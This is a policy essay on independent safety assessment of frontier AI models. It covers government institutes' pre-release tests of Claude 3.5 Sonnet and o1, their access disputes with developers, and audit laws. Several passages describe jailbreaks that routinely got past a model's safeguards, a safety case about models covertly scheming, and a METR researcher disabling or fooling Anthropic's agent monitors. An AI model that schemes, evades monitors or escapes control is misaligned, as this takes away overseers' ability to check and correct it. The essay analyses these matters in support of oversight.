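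Neither institute could withhold approval from a model the way an aviation authority can from an aeroplane. DSIT wrote that its institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe and would take no responsibility for release decisions. Its evaluations were not pass/fail tests. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) called the institute "a secondary check". The institute took over part of the testing, but the developer still judged whether the evidence as a whole was good enough.

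UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* later explained that the science was too young to support certificates. This is a reasonable argument against certificates, because an official stamp based on weak tests could falsely reassure people. It is a weaker argument against a power to delay a release while testers ask for more evidence.

Both institutes were financially independent of the developers because they received public money, but the amounts were very different. Britain initially gave the taskforce £100 million. It promised to maintain the 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute still needed it. The US Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute in the 2024 financial year.

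The British institute was still small in February 2024, with 23 technical researchers, and its chair hoped for 50 to 60 by the end of the year (Hogarth 2024, *Third progress report*). By May it had more than 30 and had announced an office in San Francisco, close to the developers (UK AISI, *Fourth progress report*).

### How a test before release runs

To test a model, an institute first needs an agreement with the developer. On 29 August 2024, the American institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that provided for access to their major new models before and after release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, it also planned to work closely with the British institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) notes that the agreements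 were not legally binding.

UK AISI could not test every model, so it chose those most likely to have dangerous abilities. It estimated this partly from the computing power used in training, and also considered how widely available the model would be. Its staff designed the tests, had them reviewed and drafted the report before the model arrived. This saved time when a release was close and made it harder to change the method afterwards to suit the results.

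The institute wanted both the version of the model that the developer planned to release and a "helpful-only" version, which tries to answer harmful requests instead of refusing them. To measure the model's full abilities, the institute also wanted to be able to switch off other safeguards and train the model further. It asked for regular discussions with the developer's engineers and for the results of the developer's own tests.

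UK AISI described this as the access that good testing needs, but the institute may not always have had it. To keep its tests secret, it also wanted developers to promise not to log them, since a company that recorded the questions could train a later model on them, even by accident.

In 2024, UK AISI was piloting three tiers of testing, in which a worrying or surprising result at one tier would lead to the next:

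| Tier | What the testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Run automated tests across many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report |
| Standard | Adapt the tests to the model by hand, devise new attacks and have experts probe it | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Have experts examine it in depth, and sometimes study whether people perform better with its help | Several weeks |

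A developer that allows only a week therefore limits the institute largely to automated tests. These can miss a danger, and then nobody starts the deeper tests that might find it. UK AISI acknowledged that it did not know how often this would happen. One option it considered was to do most of the testing on an earlier, similar model, but the testers would then have to show that the two models were similar enough.

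After testing, the institute reports to the developer. A British government spokesperson told the *Financial Times* that the government expected companies to act on any risks before launch, China Daily reported. The public sees less than the developer does, because UK AISI publishes only some of its results and leaves out commercial secrets and national security information. It also keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can prepare a model for the tests. Readers must therefore trust the institute, as passengers trust an aviation authority.

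### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In autumn 2024, the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic mentioned the test when it released the model on 22 October, and the institutes published their findings four weeks later. In their technical report, the institutes described their testing time only as "a limited period of access" (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

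The two institutes ran their own tests and discussed methods and results with each other. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. Staff first practised on a separate set of tasks and corrected faults in their own software, so that a broken tool would not make the model look less capable than it was.

In many tests the model worked as an agent that could take actions as well as answer questions. It received a task and a list of tools, then proposed a command. The testers' software ran the command on an isolated computer and returned the result. This repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. In the cyber tests, the model had to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. It had ten attempts at each challenge and passed if at least one succeeded.

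UK AISI's experts graded each challenge by the skill it required. An "apprentice" challenge suited someone with one to three years of professional experience. When the model failed, the testers sometimes gave it hints to see how much help it needed. In one hard challenge, it consistently found two of the three weaknesses but could not exploit the crucial one, even with hints.

The public could learn little about the gravest risks from the biology results. The American institute asked the model multiple-choice questions about ordinary laboratory research and none about biological weapons. The model scored well below human experts on most kinds of question, but with suitable software tools it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings.

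The American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and most of them got past the safeguards. UK AISI added jailbreaks of its own and also succeeded routinely. The institutes shared their initial findings with Anthropic before the release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* notes that other models had the same weakness and that developers have further ways to prevent misuse. Both points are fair, but there was no agreed failure rate at which Anthropic would have had to delay the release.

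### The joint test of o1

OpenAI released its o1 model on 5 December 2024, and the institutes published their findings on 18 December. This time they did not test safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that they had received an early version without all the protections planned for release. That version also made errors when it used tools, so the testers had to write software to help it recover.

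The American institute had help from government experts whom few private evaluators could call on. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that experts from the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency helped with the cyber tests, and that health and homeland security officials helped with the biology tests.

The institutes compared each new model with several older ones. These were the main scores:

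| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: cyber challenges for a technical non-expert | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: cyber challenges for an apprentice | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine learning model | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
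| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

o1 showed its clearest advance on the American cyber challenges, where it solved every challenge that any comparison model solved and three more in cryptography. But with only 40 challenges, each score had a standard error of about eight percentage points, so a different selection could have narrowed or removed the gap.

The apprentice scores were even less certain. The upgraded Claude scored 36% in its own test and 46% a few weeks later, when it served as the comparison for o1. This level had only 13 or 14 challenges, so a small change in the tasks or the software could change the score a lot. The institutes also reported o1's score as 46% in one part of their report and 36% in another. The lower figure matches their detailed results and their public summary.

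Both reports warn against taking the results as a sign that a model is "safe or appropriate for release". The institutes tested a narrow range of abilities and spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost. UK AISI added that it had too little time to assess the upper limit of o1's abilities. These limits make the tests more useful for finding dangerous abilities than for ruling them out. A model that fails a task may still be able to do it if the testers use a better method.

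The scores are now outdated. OpenAI's Astra took full control of a hardened operating system less than two years after an earlier model failed most apprentice challenges.

### Disputes over access

In February 2024, the *Financial Times* described the limits of relying on voluntary agreements for such a fast-moving technology. Hogarth answered that companies had agreed to tests before release and that his institute was putting this into practice.

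That May, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee expressed concern at suggestions that some developers had not given the institute access. Its notice, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, urged the next government to name any company that had refused and to publish its reasons. The notice did not name any such company, so it is hard to tell how common refusals were.

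A later, better-documented case is Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had not answered questions about whether either institute had tested the model, although it had given earlier Gemini models to UK AISI. In August, Google DeepMind told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after its release.

Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its international promises, partly because it had taken more than a month to publish detailed safety results. The company replied that it was honouring its commitments. In April, a Google executive had explained the missing safety report by calling the release "experimental", although Google had already offered the model to all its free users. Testing after release can still improve safeguards, but it can't inform the decision to release.

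Before he became Britain's technology secretary in July 2024, Peter Kyle said during the election campaign that he would require leading companies to share their safety tests. The new government's response to the committee welcomed the findings on the need for legislation, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Governance of AI*. But in October 2025, Narayan (2025), a minister in the same department, still described testing as a voluntary collaboration, in *Artificial Intelligence*. He said the institute had tested more than 30 models since it opened. Developers could refuse, and in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

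### New names in 2025

On 14 February 2025, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Kyle announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, describes the change as a shift in focus from bias and misinformation to cyberattacks, fraud and biological weapons. The institute also set up a team with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, to study the use of AI in crime.

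The change most affected research on social harms. A year earlier, the institute had published an experiment in which a model recommended a diplomatic career to a teenager with affluent parents 93% of the time, but only 13% of the time when the parents were poorer. Such work no longer fitted the institute's stated priorities. Tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks had been central from the start, so the change affected them less.

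The American institute changed more. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, and in June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, dropped "Safety" from the institute's name and called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its work on cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also gained tasks that served American industry, including assessing foreign AI systems and opposing foreign rules that the government considered burdensome for American companies. The centre can still test American models rigorously, but the government has also asked it to help their developers compete.

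## 2024 to 2026: safety engineers object, and the reply that outsiders lack expertise and computing power

Government testing gave developers a second set of results, but developers still made the final judgement. From late 2024, specialists in safety-critical systems criticised that arrangement. Many of their complaints concern missing hazard analyses or loose terminology. Two concern independence, namely that developers verify their own work and that they decide how much risk is acceptable.

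### Verifying the work and setting the limit

In November 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby described eight steps that engineers follow when they build a critical system such as an autopilot. One step is verification by people separate from the developers, both technically and organisationally, to a degree that depends on how critical the system is. The paper covers this independence in only a few lines, reporting it as normal practice without measuring its effect.

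Bloomfield and Rushby also write that deciding how safe is safe enough is a social and political question, because it depends on who bears a risk and who benefits from it. They give the example of Britain, where a public inquiry into nuclear safety led the safety regulator to publish how it decides which risks are tolerable.

In April 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West addressed this question in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They start from Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later pioneered the calculation of nuclear risks. Starr held that in a democracy, technologists should only estimate a risk, and society should decide whether to tolerate it. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he equated with the risks of routine living. Anyone could dispute that number, but according to Khlaaf and Myers West,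 AI companies now choose their own limits "without independent scrutiny".

One of their examples is Google DeepMind's framework, which at the time used a safety case to set the target for a model's safeguards. In older industries, an analysis of what society will accept sets the target first, and the safety case then argues that the system meets it. A company that does both in one document can choose a target that its model already meets.

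Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about military uses and dismiss many fears about powerful AI as speculative. That dismissal is hard to defend after what Astra did in OpenAI's cyber tests the following year. But their argument about who sets the limit does not depend on it, and becomes stronger as models become more dangerous.

Feakins and colleagues took a milder position in March 2026. They compare the capability levels in frontier frameworks with safety integrity levels. Safety integrity levels usually rest on industry standards, whereas each frontier developer sets its own capability levels. They also ask who decides what counts as a hazard, and whether, for example, a model pursuing a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the damage could reach billions of dollars. They want regulators and users to help decide how much risk is tolerable, and they suggest common industry standards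 for particular hazards. Within those constraints, the developer would still decide whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

### "A fabricated option"

In an online discussion in 2024, an Anthropic employee wrote that no third party seemed able to carry out a strong audit of the company. The employee said that outside audit "feels to me like a fabricated option rather than lack of ambition". In the meantime, Anthropic was asking outside experts for comments and helping to fund new evaluators. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, had similarly said he thought the most urgent safety problem Anthropic could not directly solve was the need for respected outside organisations to judge such questions.

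Neither of them opposed outside assessment in principle. They doubted that anyone was ready to do it. The strongest version of their case combines four premises:

1. The people who understand frontier models best work for the developers, because few others have such models to learn from.
2. Discovering everything a model can do takes more computing power than outsiders can afford.
3. Developers cannot safely give outsiders their research secrets or a model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run a copy of it.
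4. Models change faster than an assessor can work.

If all four hold, a review by outsiders would be shallower, slower and less secure than the developer's own, yet the public might trust it more. In the same discussion, a staff member at METR described its related worry that people would believe METR officially oversaw all the developers and would warn the public of any serious danger.

The METR representative nevertheless rejected the employee's explanation. The representative acknowledged that METR had limited capacity and could not promise thorough evaluations for every leading developer at short notice, which was "understandably annoying for labs", but argued that developers' willingness to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity or expertise. METR could, for example, review a developer's test plan or place one of its staff inside the company, both of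 which take less work than a full evaluation. Both sides had an interest in the answers they gave, because METR wanted access and Anthropic would have had to grant it.

The four premises concern verification, so they offer little support for letting developers set the limit on risk. Deciding how many deaths are tolerable does not require access to a model's weights or large amounts of computing power. Technical knowledge does help turn such a limit into something testable, as Anthropic found with its threshold for automated research, which is a reason for developers to advise whoever sets the limit.

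### Six outsiders and a published safety case

Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, which gave outsiders an unusual chance to test the premise that they lack the expertise to judge such evidence. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a model could do this only if it could hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can and had at least a basic understanding of its own situation. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities.

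Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues examined this argument from documents alone in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four months of one person's work in total. They had backgrounds in safety engineering, machine learning and AI governance, but some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

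The reviewers first read the case separately to avoid adopting each other's opinions. They then worked out for themselves how a model inside Google could cause severe harm, and compared the results with DeepMind's reasoning. Two of them each took one branch of the argument, looked for flaws in every step, and criticised each other's findings.

The reviewers' most damaging objection, which required no knowledge of Gemini, was that a scheming model with privileged access might not need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Nobody had hidden the fault, but ordinary controls failed to stop a single bad change with privileged access. The reviewers' second example is weaker because the loss was less than half of the $1 billion they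 had chosen as the financial threshold for severe harm. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a software error.

The reviewers had to choose a threshold for "severe harm" because DeepMind's paper did not define it. The paper also did not specify whether "internal deployment" meant use by DeepMind's own staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The claim that normal oversight prevents human employees from doing severe harm rested on a short analogy, without worked examples. The reviewers found the test results moderately good evidence that Gemini performed poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but weak evidence that it lacked the same abilities in real use.

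Some of this criticism may be too harsh. The reviewers judged the document by the standard for a release decision, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or had written it only as research. Bloomfield also helped to develop the review method, so the paper is not a neutral test of that method. But the CrowdStrike example is a good objection whoever raises it, and it undermines an assumption that DeepMind's specialists had relied on.

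Safety engineers know more than developers about how safety arguments fail, but less about how a model works. The reviewers mainly lacked information that only DeepMind could supply, such as who would use the model and what would supervise it.

People also take their knowledge of frontier models with them when they change employers. UK AISI has 100 or more technical staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, also came from the leading laboratories. People with such careers can judge technical evidence, although they may have friends at their former employers or own shares in them. The American institute is much weaker. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes it as "tiny" and without a permanent leader. It has also changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation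 and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

Even a real shortage of experts would not justify developer self-assessment. The FAA, which also lacks experts, uses designees. A government could likewise authorise some of a developer's engineers to judge evidence on its behalf. The assessors would be less financially independent, but the company's managers would no longer make the final decision.

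### What a thorough test costs

Good evidence supports the premise about computing power. A model works on a long task by producing tokens, which are short pieces of text, and more tokens give it more chances to plan, try things and correct mistakes. When UK AISI raised the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on software engineering tasks rose by about 25%. The latest models scored even higher with more than 100 million.

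In cyber tests, alongside similar work by the security company Irregular, UK AISI found that newer models also make better use of a large allowance than older ones. Tests with a limit that was generous for last year's model may therefore miss much of what this year's can do. In July 2026, the institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

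Even tests described as expensive can cost little compared with a frontier developer's research budget. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, an online summary of the cyber tests, reports that a run with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and $60 at most. Giving a model 100 such tasks, with ten attempts at each, would cost about $10,000 at the average price and $60,000 if every run cost the maximum. Frontier developers spend billions of dollars a year on research, and $60,000 is 0.006% of $1 billion.

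The DeepMind review would also have been cheap. Even assuming a generous $25,000 per month of a specialist's time, four months would cost $100,000, or 0.01% of a billion dollars.

These sums exclude the work of writing the tasks, building the software that lets the model use tools, and checking whether the model caused a failure. They also exclude the human participants needed to study whether a model helps people do something dangerous. Costs rise further as evaluators move to tasks that would take a person weeks, so the same budget covers fewer attempts. To save money, UK AISI suggests repeating a test only until the result is precise enough, instead of fixing the number of attempts in advance.

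Evaluators' budgets vary widely. UK AISI has £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. In October 2026, the government announced a further £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The US Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million for 2026, out of $1.85 billion for its parent agency, NIST, according to Federal Budget IQ. That is the same ceiling as in 2024, and about a ninth of the British institute's annual funding. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR estimated that each of its three main programmes could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in total.

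Britain's institute can afford demanding tests. The American institute could pay for many individual tests but would struggle to maintain a large team of specialists. This is a reason to give evaluators more money, and developers could also supply the computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic have already agreed to give a new British laboratory for AI and biosecurity up to £200 million in credits for using their models, about three times UK AISI's annual funding. Credits for an assessor would need to come without conditions, so that a developer could not withdraw them after a bad report.

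### Judging a test without repeating it

An assessor can often judge a test without rerunning it. Assessors under IEC 61508 do this routinely, and DeepMind's outside reviewers needed no computing power beyond their own laptops or office computers.

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 30% of a set of cyber tasks with 10 million tokens per attempt, and concludes that the model is not dangerous. The assessor asks for the success rates at 1, 3 and 10 million tokens, which are 10%, 20% and 30%. The rate was still rising when the test stopped, so the developer has not found the model's limit. The assessor can reject the conclusion and ask the developer to pay for a longer test. In UK AISI's cyber tests, according to the online summary, models solved about 8% of the harder tasks only after the token allowance rose from 10 million to 50 million.

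This approach fails if the developer's records are wrong or incomplete, so an assessor needs the right to rerun a sample of the tests. Aviation authorities do something similar when they follow selected requirements through a manufacturer's records. Rerunning 5% of a developer's tests takes roughly 5% of the original computing power, and a developer that cannot predict which tests will be chosen has a reason to keep all its records accurate.

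A developer with a thousand times an assessor's computing power can find more dangerous abilities, but it cannot prove that none remain. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing a model from the outside gives very low confidence however hard the testers try, and that critical systems need different methods of development and justification. Someone must still judge whether the evidence is sufficient, and more computing power gives the developer no advantage in making that judgement.

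### Weights, secrets and access

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access to their models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that even someone who can only send a model questions may be able to extract some of its training data or use its answers to train a rival. Theft of the model's weights would be worse, because the thief could remove its safeguards.

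But an assessor can work on the developer's own machines without taking away a copy of the weights. Brundage and colleagues note that independent auditors in many industries already examine sensitive information and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR used the most capable internal models at four competing companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information such as how the companies used them. One METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic for several weeks to test the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, though they would have caught the attempts almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes. This result is also evidence against the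 claim that outsiders lack the expertise to find anything useful.

How much access an assessor needs depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues tested this with three simulated audits, training a small neural network to act as the auditor in each. They varied how far the auditor could see inside a model, how many queries it could make, and its own size, which represented its computing power.

| The auditor's task | Models under audit | What helped most |
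|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and computing power |
| Detect when a developer passes off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to the model's internal layers |
| Detect lies in a language model's replies | Four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one internal layer, with modest gains from queries and computing power |

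A developer that refuses to show an auditor the inside of its model can therefore sometimes compensate by allowing more queries, but not easily when the auditor needs to know whether the developer is passing on the model's real answers. This suggests that access to the model's internals matters most when the developer is least trusted. The experiments were small, with the largest auditor network having only about 200,000 parameters, and they do not show how much computing power an assessor needs to find the limits of a frontier model.

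The investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face breach shows the difference between lacking resources and lacking access. Goyal and colleagues report that three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, answered seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. A larger computing budget would not have given them access to that model.

Developers decide who can access their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) observes, and researchers who probe a model risk losing access or facing legal threats. This also weakens the premise that outsiders lack expertise. If outsiders can learn to assess frontier models only by working with those models, a developer that restricts access helps create the shortage of expertise it complains about. Legitimate secrecy is a reason to vet assessors, limit what they publish, and use a few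 trusted assessors rather than many, but it does not require those few to work for the developer.

### Reviews that take longer than a release

Time is the most serious practical difficulty. The review of DeepMind's safety case lasted three months, while OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning about it. The reviewers completed only one round of criticism and did not wait for DeepMind to respond or check any corrections. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether a faster review is possible.

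The reviewers' own account suggests that a faster review is possible. Six people working full-time would need about three weeks for the same amount of work, if they could divide it efficiently. The reviewers spent much of their effort reconstructing material that DeepMind had not supplied, including a hazard analysis and a system description. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents. A developer that wants a quick review can prepare those documents while it builds the model.

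An assessor could also start before the final weeks, as in the staged assessments of IEC 61511. An assessor who has reviewed the threat analysis, the test plan and the safeguards for an earlier model needs to examine only what has changed. Bloomfield and Rushby add that software can automate parts of this work. They took part in a US military research programme that built tools to feed new evidence into an assurance case (the broader term for a safety case), though some of the tools were still immature.

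The premise about speed also applies to the developer's own staff. If judging a safety case properly takes four months, an internal reviewer also needs four months, less any time saved by already knowing the system. A company that allows only a week gets a superficial review whether the assessor is internal or independent. Time pressure is therefore mainly a reason to start the review earlier or release the system later.

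Some judgements will still go out of date. DeepMind's safety case relies on its model lacking certain abilities, including an understanding of its own situation. The case's reviewers noted that this understanding makes a model more useful, so the company has commercial reasons to develop it. They recommend that such a case specify which observations would invalidate it.

METR's answer is to assess a whole company at intervals instead of each model at release. Its 2026 report covered models that companies were already using internally, and METR considers this approach much more promising for the risk that models act against their developers' intentions. The approach suits that risk because it can arise before any release. It works less well for a sudden jump in ability, since a model that appears a week after one assessment may be in use for months before the next.

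## 2025 to 2026: how far AI laws and codes require outside assessment

A developer can refuse outside assessment unless a law or binding agreement requires it. As of December 2026, no US law in force required anyone outside the developer to judge the safety evidence for a frontier model, though Illinois has passed a law that will require audits from 2028. The European Union relies on a voluntary code, and Britain has only proposals.

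When laws provide for outside review, it is often a compliance audit, which is narrower than a safety assessment. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each model on 100 virology questions before release and to treat a score below 60 as safe. The questions cover textbook knowledge but not laboratory work. The model scores 55 and the developer releases it. An auditor would find that the developer had kept its promise, while a safety assessor would object that the test could not detect the danger.

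### Audit duties that California and New York dropped

State senator Scott Wiener's *SB 1047* would have required developers of the largest models to hire a third-party auditor every year from January 2026. The auditor would have checked compliance with the bill, including its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Auditors would have found it hard to confirm compliance with that ban without judging the safety evidence.

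Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main stated objection was that it selected models by size and cost instead of by how people used them, which could give the public a false sense of security. He then commissioned an expert group, which recommended outside assessment. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* quotes the group's final report, in which the group called "transparency and independent risk assessment" essential for aligning commercial incentives with public welfare.

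Wiener's next bill, *SB 53*, followed this advice for a while. The July 2025 version required annual outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California Assembly's privacy committee. The late start was meant to give an auditing industry time to grow. The legislature removed the audit requirement before passing the bill that September.

Under the law as enacted, a large developer must publish a report with each new frontier model. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the report must cover, among other things, "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that involved none can comply by saying so.

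New York's RAISE Act, as the governor signed it on 19 December 2025, required an annual independent audit of a developer's safety protocols, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But she had negotiated changes with lawmakers, and on 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that dropped the audit. The amendment also dropped a ban on deploying models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. That left a disclosure duty like California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives 1 January 2027 as the date the law takes effect, so the audit requirement was removed before it applied to any developer.

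### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the requirement covers developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor must have suitable expertise and none of the conflicts of interest specified in the law, and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. Within 30 days the developer must send the report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, and publish a redacted version.

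The developer hires the auditor and writes most of the rules that the auditor applies. The law requires a framework that defines thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses the thresholds. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher of The Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' safety promises, writes that Anthropic published a separate and much thinner framework to satisfy SB 53 instead of submitting its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Gallagher, this framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. An auditor who checked Anthropic against it would probably find that the company had complied.

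The Illinois audit could still catch a developer that skipped a promised test or misreported a result. It offers less protection against a badly chosen test, like the virology questions.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic risks", including loss of control and help with biological weapons. The Act's recitals allow the testing to be internal or external. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, is stricter. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to having both their own staff and independent evaluators test their models. The independent evaluators need expertise in the risk being tested, experience of testing models, and adequate information security.

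The Code allows two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. Its scores on simple benchmarks must be no higher, and the developer must know of no difference that would increase the risk.
- The developer looked for qualified evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

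A new flagship model should rarely qualify for the first exception, because it is usually more capable than the last one, but the developer makes that comparison itself. The second exception addresses the complaint that there are too few evaluators, but a developer that offers little time or poor access may attract no suitable applicants. A developer that used no outside evaluators must still justify this in its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

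Even when outsiders test a model, the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, as it does after a test by the British institute.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

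These powers apply to the Act and not directly to the Code. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still meet the Act's requirements, but it may try to show that it does without using outside evaluators. The AI Office could then find Meta's evidence inadequate. This means a public body can overrule the developer, which neither California's nor New York's law provides for before a release.

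### Internal control or a notified body

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must use one of two routes to show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documents, then signs a declaration of conformity. This is the only route for most high-risk uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, credit scoring and education. Under the other route, a notified body (an assessor approved by a national authority) examines the same system and documents and can refuse a certificate.

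If the provider of a biometric system, such as one that identifies people by their faces, has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards, it may assess the system itself or use a notified body. If it has not fully applied them, or they do not exist, it must use a notified body. AI inside products such as medical devices follows the assessment procedure for that product.

The rule for biometrics treats a lack of agreed standards as a reason to bring in an outsider, much as IEC 61508 treats novelty.

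Most high-risk systems do not require outside assessment under the EU AI Act. According to its recitals, professional certifiers had experience with product safety but little with the other risks these systems pose, so lawmakers limited the role of notified bodies, the Act's outside assessors, "at least in an initial phase".

### Four proposals before the US Congress

By December 2026, the debate in Washington had moved from whether outsiders should assess frontier models to who should assess them and what should happen after a bad finding. In a September letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), advocacy groups had insisted that auditing "must be both mandatory and conducted independently".

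LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party for the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would undergo an annual compliance audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain an "independent verification organization" licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department. These verifiers would have access to unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards kept catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

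Fathom, a group that promotes such verifiers, says their work differs from auditing whether a company kept its word. Its opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, calls verification "an independent crash test of the products themselves". Trahan's summary is more modest, mentioning records and assessments but no right to run new tests on a model.

The July bill also defined safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A verifier would have no fixed limit to apply, and a developer could justify a considerable danger by forecasting enormous medical benefits.

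A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for a renewable 90 days on a final one. The summary describes no such suspension for a lesser finding, such as inadequate safeguards without an imminent disaster. Trahan has since revised the bill without its original Republican co-leader. The new version sets no binding federal safety standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), and no longer overrides stronger state laws.

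Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It also relies on private verifiers, but a developer would need government approval before each release of an advanced model, as with a new airliner. Under FRONTIER, by contrast, the government has to justify stopping a model. Schiff (2026) had argued in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, that Congress failed when it let social media companies regulate themselves.

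The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models against government-set standards, both before staff used them and before release. The commerce secretary could block a dangerous model. Representative Sara Jacobs says "No industry gets to police itself" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The draft comes closest to what safety engineers would expect, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. Emergency powers would apply almost immediately.

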